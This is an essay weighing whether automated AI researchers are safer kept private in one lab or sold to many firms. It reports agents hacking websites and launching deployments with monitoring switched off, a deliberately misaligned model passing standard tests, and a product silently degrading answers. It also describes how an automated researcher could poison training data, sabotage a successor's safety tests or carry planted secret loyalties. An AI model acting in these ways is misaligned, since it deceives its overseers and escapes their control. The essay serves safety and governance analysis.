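# Is AI research automation safer in one private lab or sold to many firms?

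## What it means to keep automated AI researchers private or to sell them

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does substantial parts of AI research and engineering. It proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and interprets the results. The leading AI companies already use their own best models this way to build better ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop of company researchers, academics and officials. A company with such a system can keep it for its own staff or sell the system's work to other firms.

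The choice affects safety because AI systems can be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend. Alignment risk is the chance that misaligned systems cause serious harm, including through the successors they help to build. Some people think this risk is lowest if one careful developer keeps automated researchers private. Others would sell them widely so that many firms can use them and notice their faults. An intermediate position is to have few developers and many inspectors.

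### One research task, from idea to result

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorts its researchers' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The scheme comes from the research group Epoch AI.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn to program better if the worst code were removed from its training data. Someone first has to decide whether the idea is worth the computing time. The experiment might train two small models, one on filtered code and one on the same amount of unfiltered code, and compare them on programming problems that neither has seen. Someone then has to build the filter, which will probably be another AI model that reads and grades each file. Toner and colleagues say that companies use language models as judges on a massive scale, including to filter training data. Someone also has to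 launch the two training runs and watch for crashes. When the results come in, someone has to work out whether a gap of two percentage points is real or noise, perhaps by repeating the runs. Finally, someone writes up the result and recommends the filter for the next large model. If the team agrees, that model is trained on whatever code the filter lets through.

Agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) are much better at some of this work than at the rest. OpenAI published success rates on 18 November 2026 in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded without help in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 58% of analytical assignments, 43% of assignments to build research infrastructure and 25% of assignments involving code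 that serves a finished model to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives a rate of 35% for launching a training run. So in the filter project an agent could probably monitor the run overnight, but a person would want to check how it had set the run up. People still make most of the decisions. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

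Some systems do automate the whole research process, at a smaller scale. *FARS* (2026) describes one that takes a research direction and returns a complete paper. In its first public deployment, the system produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI and kept the proposals, code and logs behind each. Human experts gave the papers much lower scores than an automated reviewer did.

### Why misalignment matters more here than in a chatbot

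A misaligned chatbot does harm through the people who talk to it, but a misaligned automated researcher can also interfere with the systems that build and check the next model. In the filter project, an agent with its own aim could give high grades to text that would pass that aim on to the next model. It could also tamper with the comparison so that a bad filter looked good, or leave a flaw in the training code that outlasts the project.

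Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe these routes in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misalignment. An agent might poison training data or the reward model, which scores another model's answers during training and so shapes what that model learns. It might also slow down research meant to reduce misalignment, or sabotage the tests on a successor so that the developer unknowingly deploys a misaligned system. They call the repetition of this process a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it and is more capable of acting on it.

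So far, this argument rests on access rather than on recorded events. None of the incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite involves a corrupted successor. Instead, agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies, and some OpenAI agents launched deployments with the monitoring switched off. But the tests that ought to catch a corrupted successor look weak. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the models the company actually uses. Anthropic's staff also read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity that its automated monitors flag each week.

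Toner and colleagues expect this to get worse as agents do more, because the research would produce fewer outputs that people can follow and leave people less time to read them. Chatbot users see the chatbot's answers, but nobody outside the company sees the grade an agent gave to one file among millions.

### Four things that "concentration" runs together

In a concentrated arrangement, one or very few developers keep automated researchers for their own use. In a distributed arrangement, many firms buy or run automated researchers, whether there is one seller or several. Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, can occur in both arrangements because a company can also sell a system it uses.

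What the buyer gets also matters. With a research service, the buyer rents an automated researcher over a network, while the seller keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on its own computers. This idea goes back to Eric Drexler's proposal of AI services. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trail the best closed models, and their makers cannot recall them.

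Someone who calls AI "concentrated" may mean that few firms build the systems, few use them, few can inspect them, or few can stop them. Each of these can change without the others changing.

| Case | Who builds | Who uses | Who can inspect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One builder, no buyers | 1 firm | 1 firm | The builder's staff | The builder |
| One builder, a thousand buyers | 1 firm | 1,001 firms | The builder's staff; buyers see only what the service returns | The seller, for everyone at once |
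| Five builders, no buyers | 5 firms | 5 firms | Each firm's staff, for its own system | Each firm, for its own system |
| Five builders, no buyers, outside inspectors | 5 firms | 5 firms | Each firm's staff and the inspectors | Each firm, and a regulator if the law empowers one |
| One builder that publishes the weights | 1 firm at first | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware, though not the training process | Nobody, once copies are out |

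If one company sells its automated researcher to a thousand firms, the arrangement counts as distributed, even though it has fewer builders than five companies that each keep their own model private. If the model sold is misaligned, all thousand firms are using a model with the same fault. This can lead to correlated failure, an error that several systems or checkers share, so that adding more of them does not reveal it. But the seller can also withdraw the model from all thousand firms in an afternoon.

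Five private developers may make different mistakes, which is of some benefit, but none of them can halt the other four. Each must consider its lead time, meaning how long the leading developer could pause before a rival caught up. A developer with a two-week lead will find it hard to spend three months looking for a fault that may not be there.

External scrutiny is the examination of a system or its developer by people the developer does not employ or control. Its depth varies widely, so the number of examiners is a limited measure of it. A few outsiders with access to internal data and staff may learn more than a thousand customers, who can test a research service's outputs at length without learning anything about its training data. Disclosure laws in California and New York call for published safety frameworks and transparency reports, which cover some of what customers cannot see.

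### Where things stood in November 2026

The leading developers combine both arrangements. They sell capable agents and also use agents heavily in-house, sometimes stronger ones than they sell.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The definition sets no success rate. In the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company's target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

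The November figures are higher. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Infobae, citing OpenAI's own report, cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI's research organisation also increased its use of agents, from 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 by the November report.

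The source of research ideas is perhaps a better guide to how far automation has got. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

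Anthropic instead rates its AI research and engineering work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February 2026, meaning that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct and approve. More than 90% of the work is at least at the next level down, where AI does large chunks under close direction. Anthropic says that no measured part of the work is fully autonomous. In the summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo and colleagues cite these figures and take the rise to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. Anthropic's definition of "leads" does not support that interpretation, and they write later in the paper that such decisions remain under human control.

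Both companies report on themselves using measures they chose, and their numbers are not comparable. One partial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Employees with the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of research progress.

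METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

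### What outsiders can buy

Any firm can rent agents that write and run research code. OpenAI values its own researchers' use of agents at the list prices it charges customers, which gives a rough idea of what it would cost another firm to match that use. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 worth. An outside laboratory would pay about $240,000 a day to give a hundred people the median amount. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models.

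Other firms cannot buy the newest models. The speed-up that METR measured came from internal models that Anthropic had not released, and Toner and colleagues note that companies often use new models for research before releasing them. That alone does not show that companies deliberately hold models back, since a model that finished training in October might simply not be ready for release in November. But one of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training in July, and four months is a long time for a competitor to be without it.

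Contracts can narrow the sale further. If a seller's terms forbade customers to build rival models with the service, a thousand firms could automate their accounting or drug research while AI research stayed with the seller. The service would be widely sold, but AI research would still be concentrated in the sense that matters for alignment risk. OpenAI's September report details the company's own use of agents but contains nothing on what customers may build with theirs, so anyone who wants to know whether a seller imposes such a ban has to read its contract. The seller would also have to enforce the ban. It can monitor requests to the service, but distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, is harder to police because the training happens on the buyer's machines.

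### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked people in the field whether companies would keep automated AI researchers private or sell them. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including staff of the leading companies, in August and September 2025.

The paper's abstract and body give different figures. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. In the body, 20 participants clearly addressed the question: ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six thought it would depend. Adding those six to the ten gives only 16, so the abstract may rest on a looser question or a separate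 count. The safer summary is that more participants expected private use than public deployment, by a margin that depends on how one asks.

The most common reason for expecting private use was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells its automated researcher speeds up its rivals. Limited computing power came up in 10 interviews. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Security came up in six, including the risk that outsiders would distil the model.

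The most common reason interviewees gave for public release was money, which came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder said that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Seven interviewees raised government intervention, reasoning that a state would not let a company keep such a system to itself. Six cited business model and culture. Four mentioned the value that customers in other fields could create with expertise the laboratories lack, and three doubted that anyone could keep the capability secret for long. Each count is the number of interviews in which a reason came up, and one person could give reasons for both sides.

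The sample is small and not random. About one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone devised the codes for the reasons, without a second coder for comparison, and Claude sorted the participants into camps. Field and colleagues don't claim that the interviews show a consensus among AI researchers. The interviews are also more than a year old, a long time given the figures above.

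The answers of the six participants who refused to choose between private use and sale have held up best so far. Some participants had suggested that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full versions for themselves, and late 2026 looks much like that. Those who expected private use were more likely to worry about oversight. One of them, a researcher at a nonprofit, called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

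## The case for one developer keeping automated researchers to itself

People who favour private use can accept that outsiders would know less, because they expect time to be the scarcest resource in AI safety. In their account, a careful developer is the first to automate AI research and doesn't sell the capability, so its rivals get no faster. Once its systems can do serious research, the developer stops making them more capable. It uses its lead for alignment work (research into getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), for testing, and for slowly widening what the systems are allowed to do. It releases a model, or a method for making models safe, only after that work.

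A few months matter because automated research might move very fast. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* that his rough median expectation was "four or five years of AI progress in a single year" once AIs match the best human experts at AI research. If he is right, a developer that continues for four months makes 16 to 20 months of progress at the ordinary rate, and its staff have four months to check it all. A developer that pauses can spend that time studying a system that isn't changing, with a large automated workforce to help.

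### What a sale does to a four-month lead

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is four months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader pauses, the rival catches up in four months. If the leader also rents out its automated researcher, and the service doubles the rival's research pace, the rival catches up in two.

More generally, the rival catches up after L / (r − f) months, where L is the lead in months of the rival's ordinary progress, r is the rival's actual pace as a multiple of its ordinary pace, and f is the pace the leader maintains on the same scale. If the leader pauses completely, f = 0.

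| What the leader does with its lead | Time it gets if the rival has no help (r = 1) | If the service adds a quarter to the rival's pace (r = 1.25) | If the service doubles the rival's pace (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses until the rival catches up | 4 months | 3.2 months | 2 months |
| Slows to half the rival's ordinary pace (f = 0.5) | 8 months | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Pauses, but resumes a month before the rival would catch up | 3 months | 2.2 months | 1 month |

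The bottom row is probably closest to what a real company would do, since few would wait until a competitor had caught up. For that company, selling shortens the pause from three months to one.

Doubling is a generous assumption, though. It is close to the whole speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, and a serious rival already has its own agents, so renting the leader's adds only the difference between the two. If that difference makes the rival a quarter faster, a complete pause shrinks by less than a month. The argument against selling is therefore strong when the leader's system is far better than its rivals', but rather weak when it is only slightly better. It also applies specifically to selling to AI developers.

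The table also leaves out revenue. A leader that refuses to sell may be unable to buy the chips it needs to stay ahead, which could shorten the lead it meant to protect. Rivals can also narrow that lead through theft or leaks, even if the leader sells nothing.

### Spending the lead

The most detailed plan for using a lead this way is a fallback to the main recommendation of *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project. That recommendation, Plan A, is a joint American and Chinese slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, lists the alternatives the scenario describes, including "Plan C: Burn the Lead". A set of working notes describes what a company should do under Plan C. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* restates those notes and credits the ideas to "Ryan and Thomas", evidently Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen,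 who co-wrote the scenario.

Their plan rests on three premises. The first is that the leader's management is careful enough to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, though Greenblatt and Larsen assume it would still be biased towards proceeding. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to count on such a company. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among its four kinds of intervention, but calls the idea highly controversial, with many of its readers apparently assuming that such projects do more harm than good.

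The developer must also actually have a lead over its rivals. Plan C assumes a lead of one to twelve months, and in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, the fictional leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. The length of the lead matters because, with only one month, a pause might end before a team had finished a single round of tests and repairs.

The third premise is that the leader uses its lead to pause and work on safety. Greenblatt and Larsen think it should pause only once its AIs are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, given some further training and alignment work. More capable systems do more safety research per month, so pausing later yields more of it. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control before then. They think advancing further before pausing would help less, because people would still have to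 understand the research well enough to trust it, and smarter AIs would end up waiting for them. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier.

The pause ends with a "handoff", after which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors and also make the strategic decisions. The company should still have some lead at that point, because its AIs also need time to proceed safely. If the alignment work has failed without anyone noticing, the handoff gives a misaligned system control of everything that follows.

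Even after the leader learns how to align powerful systems, it still has to deal with its rivals. If the method takes few extra resources, the leader can give it away and expect competitors to use it. If it takes many, competitors who are racing hard will ignore it, and the leader has to outrun them, get governments to stop them, or sabotage them. The safe release, which is the last step in the private-use argument, therefore depends on alignment being not only possible but achievable with few extra resources.

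Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because a few months of lead isn't enough for a high degree of safety. They also expect companies to do something less reasonable than the plan. They consider having the leader pause, let a rival overtake it, and offer its safety research to whoever ends up in front, but they think chief executives would push hard against this. *What's the short timeline plan?* starts from a similar expectation and calls for a safety plan for an imagined laboratory whose position is "we aren't willing to take more than a 3-month delay".

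Zvi quotes Greenblatt calling Plan A "the best plan anyone's written up". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to spread power across more companies and countries. Greenblatt's views are therefore good evidence of what a private lead could achieve, but they give little support for aiming to concentrate power when something better is available.

### Replacing the lead with a monopoly

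Advocates of a single public project start from the concern that rivals can wipe out a developer's lead in months. Banning everyone else from building the most advanced systems would let the developer stop without being overtaken by anyone the ban covers.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out such a monopoly in a draft treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people.) One purpose is "breathing space", and Forethought argues that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Member countries would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. They would also submit to oversight to verify that the models were not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. The treaty would put the monopoly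 into law, although the project could still sell access to models it had chosen to open up.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founding members 15%. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. The United States could therefore block a deployment but could not order one alone. The founders together would hold 67%, just enough to do so. Continuing to train is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so a simple majority might be enough to continue, subject to a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

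Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, and its author has since become more hesitant. He now gives more weight to the possibility that automated research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Either would also weaken the case for a private lead, because slower progress would give people more time to check each step, and a pause would be unnecessary if customers will pay for aligned systems.

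### The safeguards inside a single project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with specialists to propose seven safeguards for an AGI project run by the US government. She takes no position on whether the government should run one.

The first is a set of rules under which technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each fixed increase in the computing power used for a model, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Staff who thought the leaders were ignoring a danger could take the dispute to a panel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

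Under her pause rules, anyone on a technical team, however junior, could halt a training run at once by telling a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. She compares this power to halt training to the system in Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior staff.

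A board of technical experts would have final authority. An act of Congress would give it binding powers, which the US board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities lacks. The Department of Energy must answer that board's recommendations but may reject them. The AI board would vote before and after the first stage of training, before internal deployment, and before a model got new access or computing power. At each of these checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. Work would stop unless a supermajority voted to continue.

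An internal audit team would look for flaws in the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each checkpoint. Another division would track foreign progress and plan for crises, and a research project separate from the main one would develop ways to verify an international agreement.

The seventh safeguard is a plan for the automated researchers. The board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have, and the project would set a hard cap on how far they could speed up its work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that a thirtyfold speed-up could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. These limits go further than Plan C, in which the company lets its systems speed up research until they are ready to take it over.

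She thinks a single project could follow these rules because competition undermines them elsewhere. Companies have their own pause thresholds, but in 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project could set one standard without the risk that a laxer company would benefit. It would also have a single largest model at any time, so the board could rule on the riskiest decisions itself.

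### Who makes the leader careful?

Critics of concentration object that nothing outside a private leader forces it to be careful. The leader could use a four-month lead for alignment work, or it could keep increasing capability with no competitor close enough to recognise what is going wrong. If the only developer misjudges its own system, nobody can turn to a second developer with a different one.

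In reply, defenders of a single developer can cite *Ten people on the inside*, which argues that if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, at least some will very likely be careless about misalignment. That is a fair point against deployment by many companies, but it gives no reason to trust any particular leading developer.

The better reply is that a developer can bind itself with a board and with limits it sets before it is tempted to cross them. I find this persuasive for a public project but much less so for a company.

 

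The board Hastings-Woodhouse describes gets its powers from Congress, so the project's managers couldn't overrule it or rewrite its mandate. A private company that sets its own limits can usually change them, and is most likely to want to when a rival is catching up. The staff who would have to warn of danger also work for the people who want to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that without robust safeguards, "organizational incentives will naturally favor those with less conservative safety assessments".

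Even a board with legal force needs a way to measure safety. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that a model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested. A board that took its rules literally would then have to stop the project, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks the project should be ready for that. A government might not tolerate a long pause, particularly if it believed China was close behind. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to build the atomic bomb with too little caution. This is why she wants the people who assess foreign progress kept apart from the people building the system.

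Forethought's treaty would subject the project to outside enforcement, which a private leader lacks. The project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. But Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Its milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

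## The case for selling automated researchers to many firms

A single developer, public or private, has to build its own checks and then obey them. People who favor selling automated researchers to many firms expect rivals, customers and outside scientists to do much of the checking. Their view of AI research owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could automate all of AI research without anyone building a machine that improves itself.

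### Research as a set of services

Drexler notes that AI development already consists of separate jobs, such as designing a training method or building a benchmark. He treats each job as a service, meaning a task that a system performs for a client. In his favourite example, a very good translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but it takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Its goal extends no further than translating the current sentence, so it has no use for money or for protection against being switched off. Building a better translator is also a task with a budget and an end, and so is building a better system for building translators.

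The argument for full automation is that if AI can eventually speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do, it can eventually speed up all of AI research. Better tools would then help to produce better tools. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler described this as a whole technology base advancing at AI speed, with no single agent trying to make itself smarter.

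In the code-filter project described earlier, one service could grade the files, another could launch the training runs, and a third could check the comparison for errors, and none of them would need to have a record of the project a week later.

Drexler sees little reason for a developer to build one agent that does everything and rewrites itself. An AI that could make itself far more capable would already be good enough to do ordinary AI research, and its developer could use it for that while testing each product separately. Putting the whole research process into one autonomous system would be harder, and customers would get nothing from it that services couldn't provide. Drexler also expects developers to remove whatever a component doesn't need, because unused abilities take up computing power. He argues that components trimmed this way would have no spare capacity to think about world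 domination.

He thinks people will probably build such an agent unless someone prevents it, and that good AI services would make it easier to build. He hopes strong security services will exist by then.

### Why many systems might be safer than one

Suppose several AI systems propose answers to a question and several others criticise them. A deceptive answer gets through only if every critic misses it or doesn't report it. Drexler thinks developers can make collusion between the systems very fragile by using many critics, training them differently, giving them opposing goals and letting any one of them flag a problem. Developers can also run fixed copies that keep no memory between jobs, so that the copies can't develop an agreement to collude over time.

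One company could do all of this in-house. Drexler says that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization. Centralization makes central control easier, while dividing abilities among organisations can make them more open to and dependent on one another. He also warns that fast progress with private tools could open a wide gap between the leader and everyone else. His argument therefore favours having many different systems. Many firms renting the same model wouldn't automatically provide many independent critics, so selling automated researchers helps only if it leads to different systems.

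Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He later wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

As of late 2026, the evidence partly fits Drexler's account. OpenAI's success rates vary a lot between monitoring, analysis and coding, as one would expect if research is a bundle of different tasks. But the same general-purpose models now do many of those tasks, sometimes for hours at a stretch, and they have abilities that any one task doesn't need. The pressure to trim those extra abilities has been weaker than Drexler expected.

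His view of supervision has held up less well. He thought basic AI research could run quickly with little human involvement because its outputs don't act on the world directly, but the "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe operates through those outputs.

### Rivals and customers as watchdogs

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue for having several developers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They compare one project with several, so their arguments are more about how many projects build the AI than how many firms can buy it.

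Hadshar and Davidson point out that competitors have both the technical skill to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. Newspapers and legislators have the motive but usually lack the skill. Competitors might also publish safety research to look more responsible than one another, although Hadshar and Davidson accept that rivalry can push companies to neglect safety.

When a company sells its automated researcher, every competitor can test it. Having several developers doesn't provide this benefit if they keep their systems private. The version competitors test may be out of date, though, because the newest models aren't for sale.

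Customers can also press sellers to make their systems safer. Hadshar and Davidson expect competition to produce safer systems to the extent that customers want safety and can tell which systems are safer. For example, a drug company that rents an automated researcher might repeat a few analyses and find that the system invented some of its results. The company could complain or switch suppliers, and the seller would lose money until it fixed the fault.

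Suppose the same system is honest about drugs but slightly biased when it chooses training data for its own successor. The drug company would see nothing wrong. Even if it suspected a problem, the harm would fall mostly on other people, so it might keep paying for a tool that does its job well. A seller could also respond to complaints by training away the visible signs of a problem without fixing the cause. Customer pressure should therefore work well against ordinary unreliability but rather poorly against a system that hides what it is doing.

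### More people working on safety and defence

Wide access could also mean more people looking for faults and ways to fix them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares AI safety with medicine and aviation in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that those fields improved because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to the best scientists having to join one of a few private laboratories to work on the most advanced systems.

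He doesn't think selling access would be enough. He wants a "research commons" in which scientists from many institutions share large computing resources and state-of-the-art models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He concedes that its budget would never match those of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that working with fewer resources would lead its members to alignment techniques that the laboratories overlook.

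Price may be why he wants more than a market. Ten academics who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend roughly $6 million over 250 working days. A bank or a rival AI company could afford that, but few university safety groups could.

A seller can also make its product worse for some customers. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic had a policy in 2026 that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

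This matters for safety research because much of it involves training models. A scientist who trains a small misaligned model to see whether a new test detects it may look a lot like a competitor. If the service quietly gave her bad code, she might conclude that the test didn't work. A refusal would inconvenience her, but hidden degradation could put false results into the safety literature.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument for openness in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They would rather improve society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience, than keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they argue that email filters and web browsers are better places to stop phishing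 than the model itself. They also worry that if only a few companies can supply advanced models, a flaw in one model will affect every product that other firms have built on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, and they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. If automated research moves as fast as Greenblatt expects, defenders would have far less time to adapt. Someone who accepts his forecast can still want better defences, but can't count on normal business activity to produce them in time.

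Drexler also hopes that defence can win, but his approach requires a great deal of preparation. In his account, a world with superintelligent security services could coexist with hostile superintelligent agents. AI systems would first compete to invent attacks and defences. Governments or other institutions would then deploy the defences before the threat appeared, and monitor for dangerous physical capabilities. Drexler accepts that widely available AI services could help criminals and other bad actors in the meantime. If a seller gave everyone access on the same day, defenders would have no head start over attackers.

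### Power, and loyalties nobody can see

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power a single project would give whoever controls it. The project would have no Western competitor with similar systems and less reason to sell its best ones, so everyone else would work with poorer tools. It would probably also be closer to the US government, because officials would not have to divide their limited attention among several projects. The law could require the project to sell access, but a government can drop a rule more easily than a company in a competitive market can stop selling.

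Much of the case for selling to many firms concerns a different danger from misalignment. If a president used obedient AI systems to stay in office illegally, the systems would be doing what their user intended. Better alignment techniques wouldn't prevent that, and they might make the president's plan more reliable. A misaligned system, by contrast, could cause a disaster that nobody in charge wanted.

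Secret loyalties involve both dangers. They are hidden instructions or training that make an AI system serve a particular person or group. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes them as one way a small group could seize power. Its summary warns that a chief executive could use AI's research and hacking abilities to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

At a company where people do the research, an executive who wanted to make a model secretly loyal to them would probably need help from several engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell others. Automated researchers partly remove that obstacle. The executive could tell an agent to slip a few thousand examples into the training data, each teaching the next model to favour the executive's interests in certain rare situations. The model would otherwise behave normally. If it later helped build its own successor,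 it could pass the loyalty on.

A model secretly loyal to an executive is aligned from the executive's point of view but misaligned from that of the company's board, staff and customers. Detecting that loyalty is much the same problem as detecting accidental misalignment. Standard tests missed the model that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately misaligned. This suggests that passing the usual tests is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, though it doesn't show that someone could plant a loyalty to a named person and keep it hidden through years of use.

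Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could more easily plant secret loyalties in AI systems because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose them. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

The advice to governments points to a weakness in selling widely from one source. If a thousand firms and a defence ministry all rent the same model, and it is secretly loyal to one person, that person has an agent inside every one of them. Having more builders protects against this danger, but selling one builder's model to more buyers could increase it unless some of them can audit the model properly.

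Hadshar and Davidson say it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, but they call even that very uncertain. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. They leave some questions open, including security against theft.

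Their guess depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. They say a higher risk of AI takeover could reverse their view, but they doubt that centralizing would reduce that risk much, since China might speed up in response. For someone concerned only with misalignment, the argument about secret loyalties still applies, but much of the argument about power does not.

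Their remedies for concentrated power also conflict with the plan to use a private lead for safety work. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. They also suggest making it sell rivals the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Both measures would spread power but shorten the time the leader could pause.

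One proposed compromise is for a single central project to do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would have a choice of sellers, but any fault from the first stage could reach every customer.

### Harm that no single system causes

Selling automated researchers widely could go wrong even when every system does roughly what its owner wants. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calls this kind of outcome multipolar failure, and his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a hypothetical example. Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, at a speed and complexity that people can't follow. Together they use up resources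 that humans need to survive, though nobody intended this. Replacing one company with a more careful one wouldn't help much, because a less careful competitor would take its business.

Automated AI research could follow a similar course. A thousand firms might each tell their rented researcher to improve the firm's products, and every researcher might pass its safety tests. The firms would come to rely on one another's models and data, and none of them would choose how fast the whole process went.

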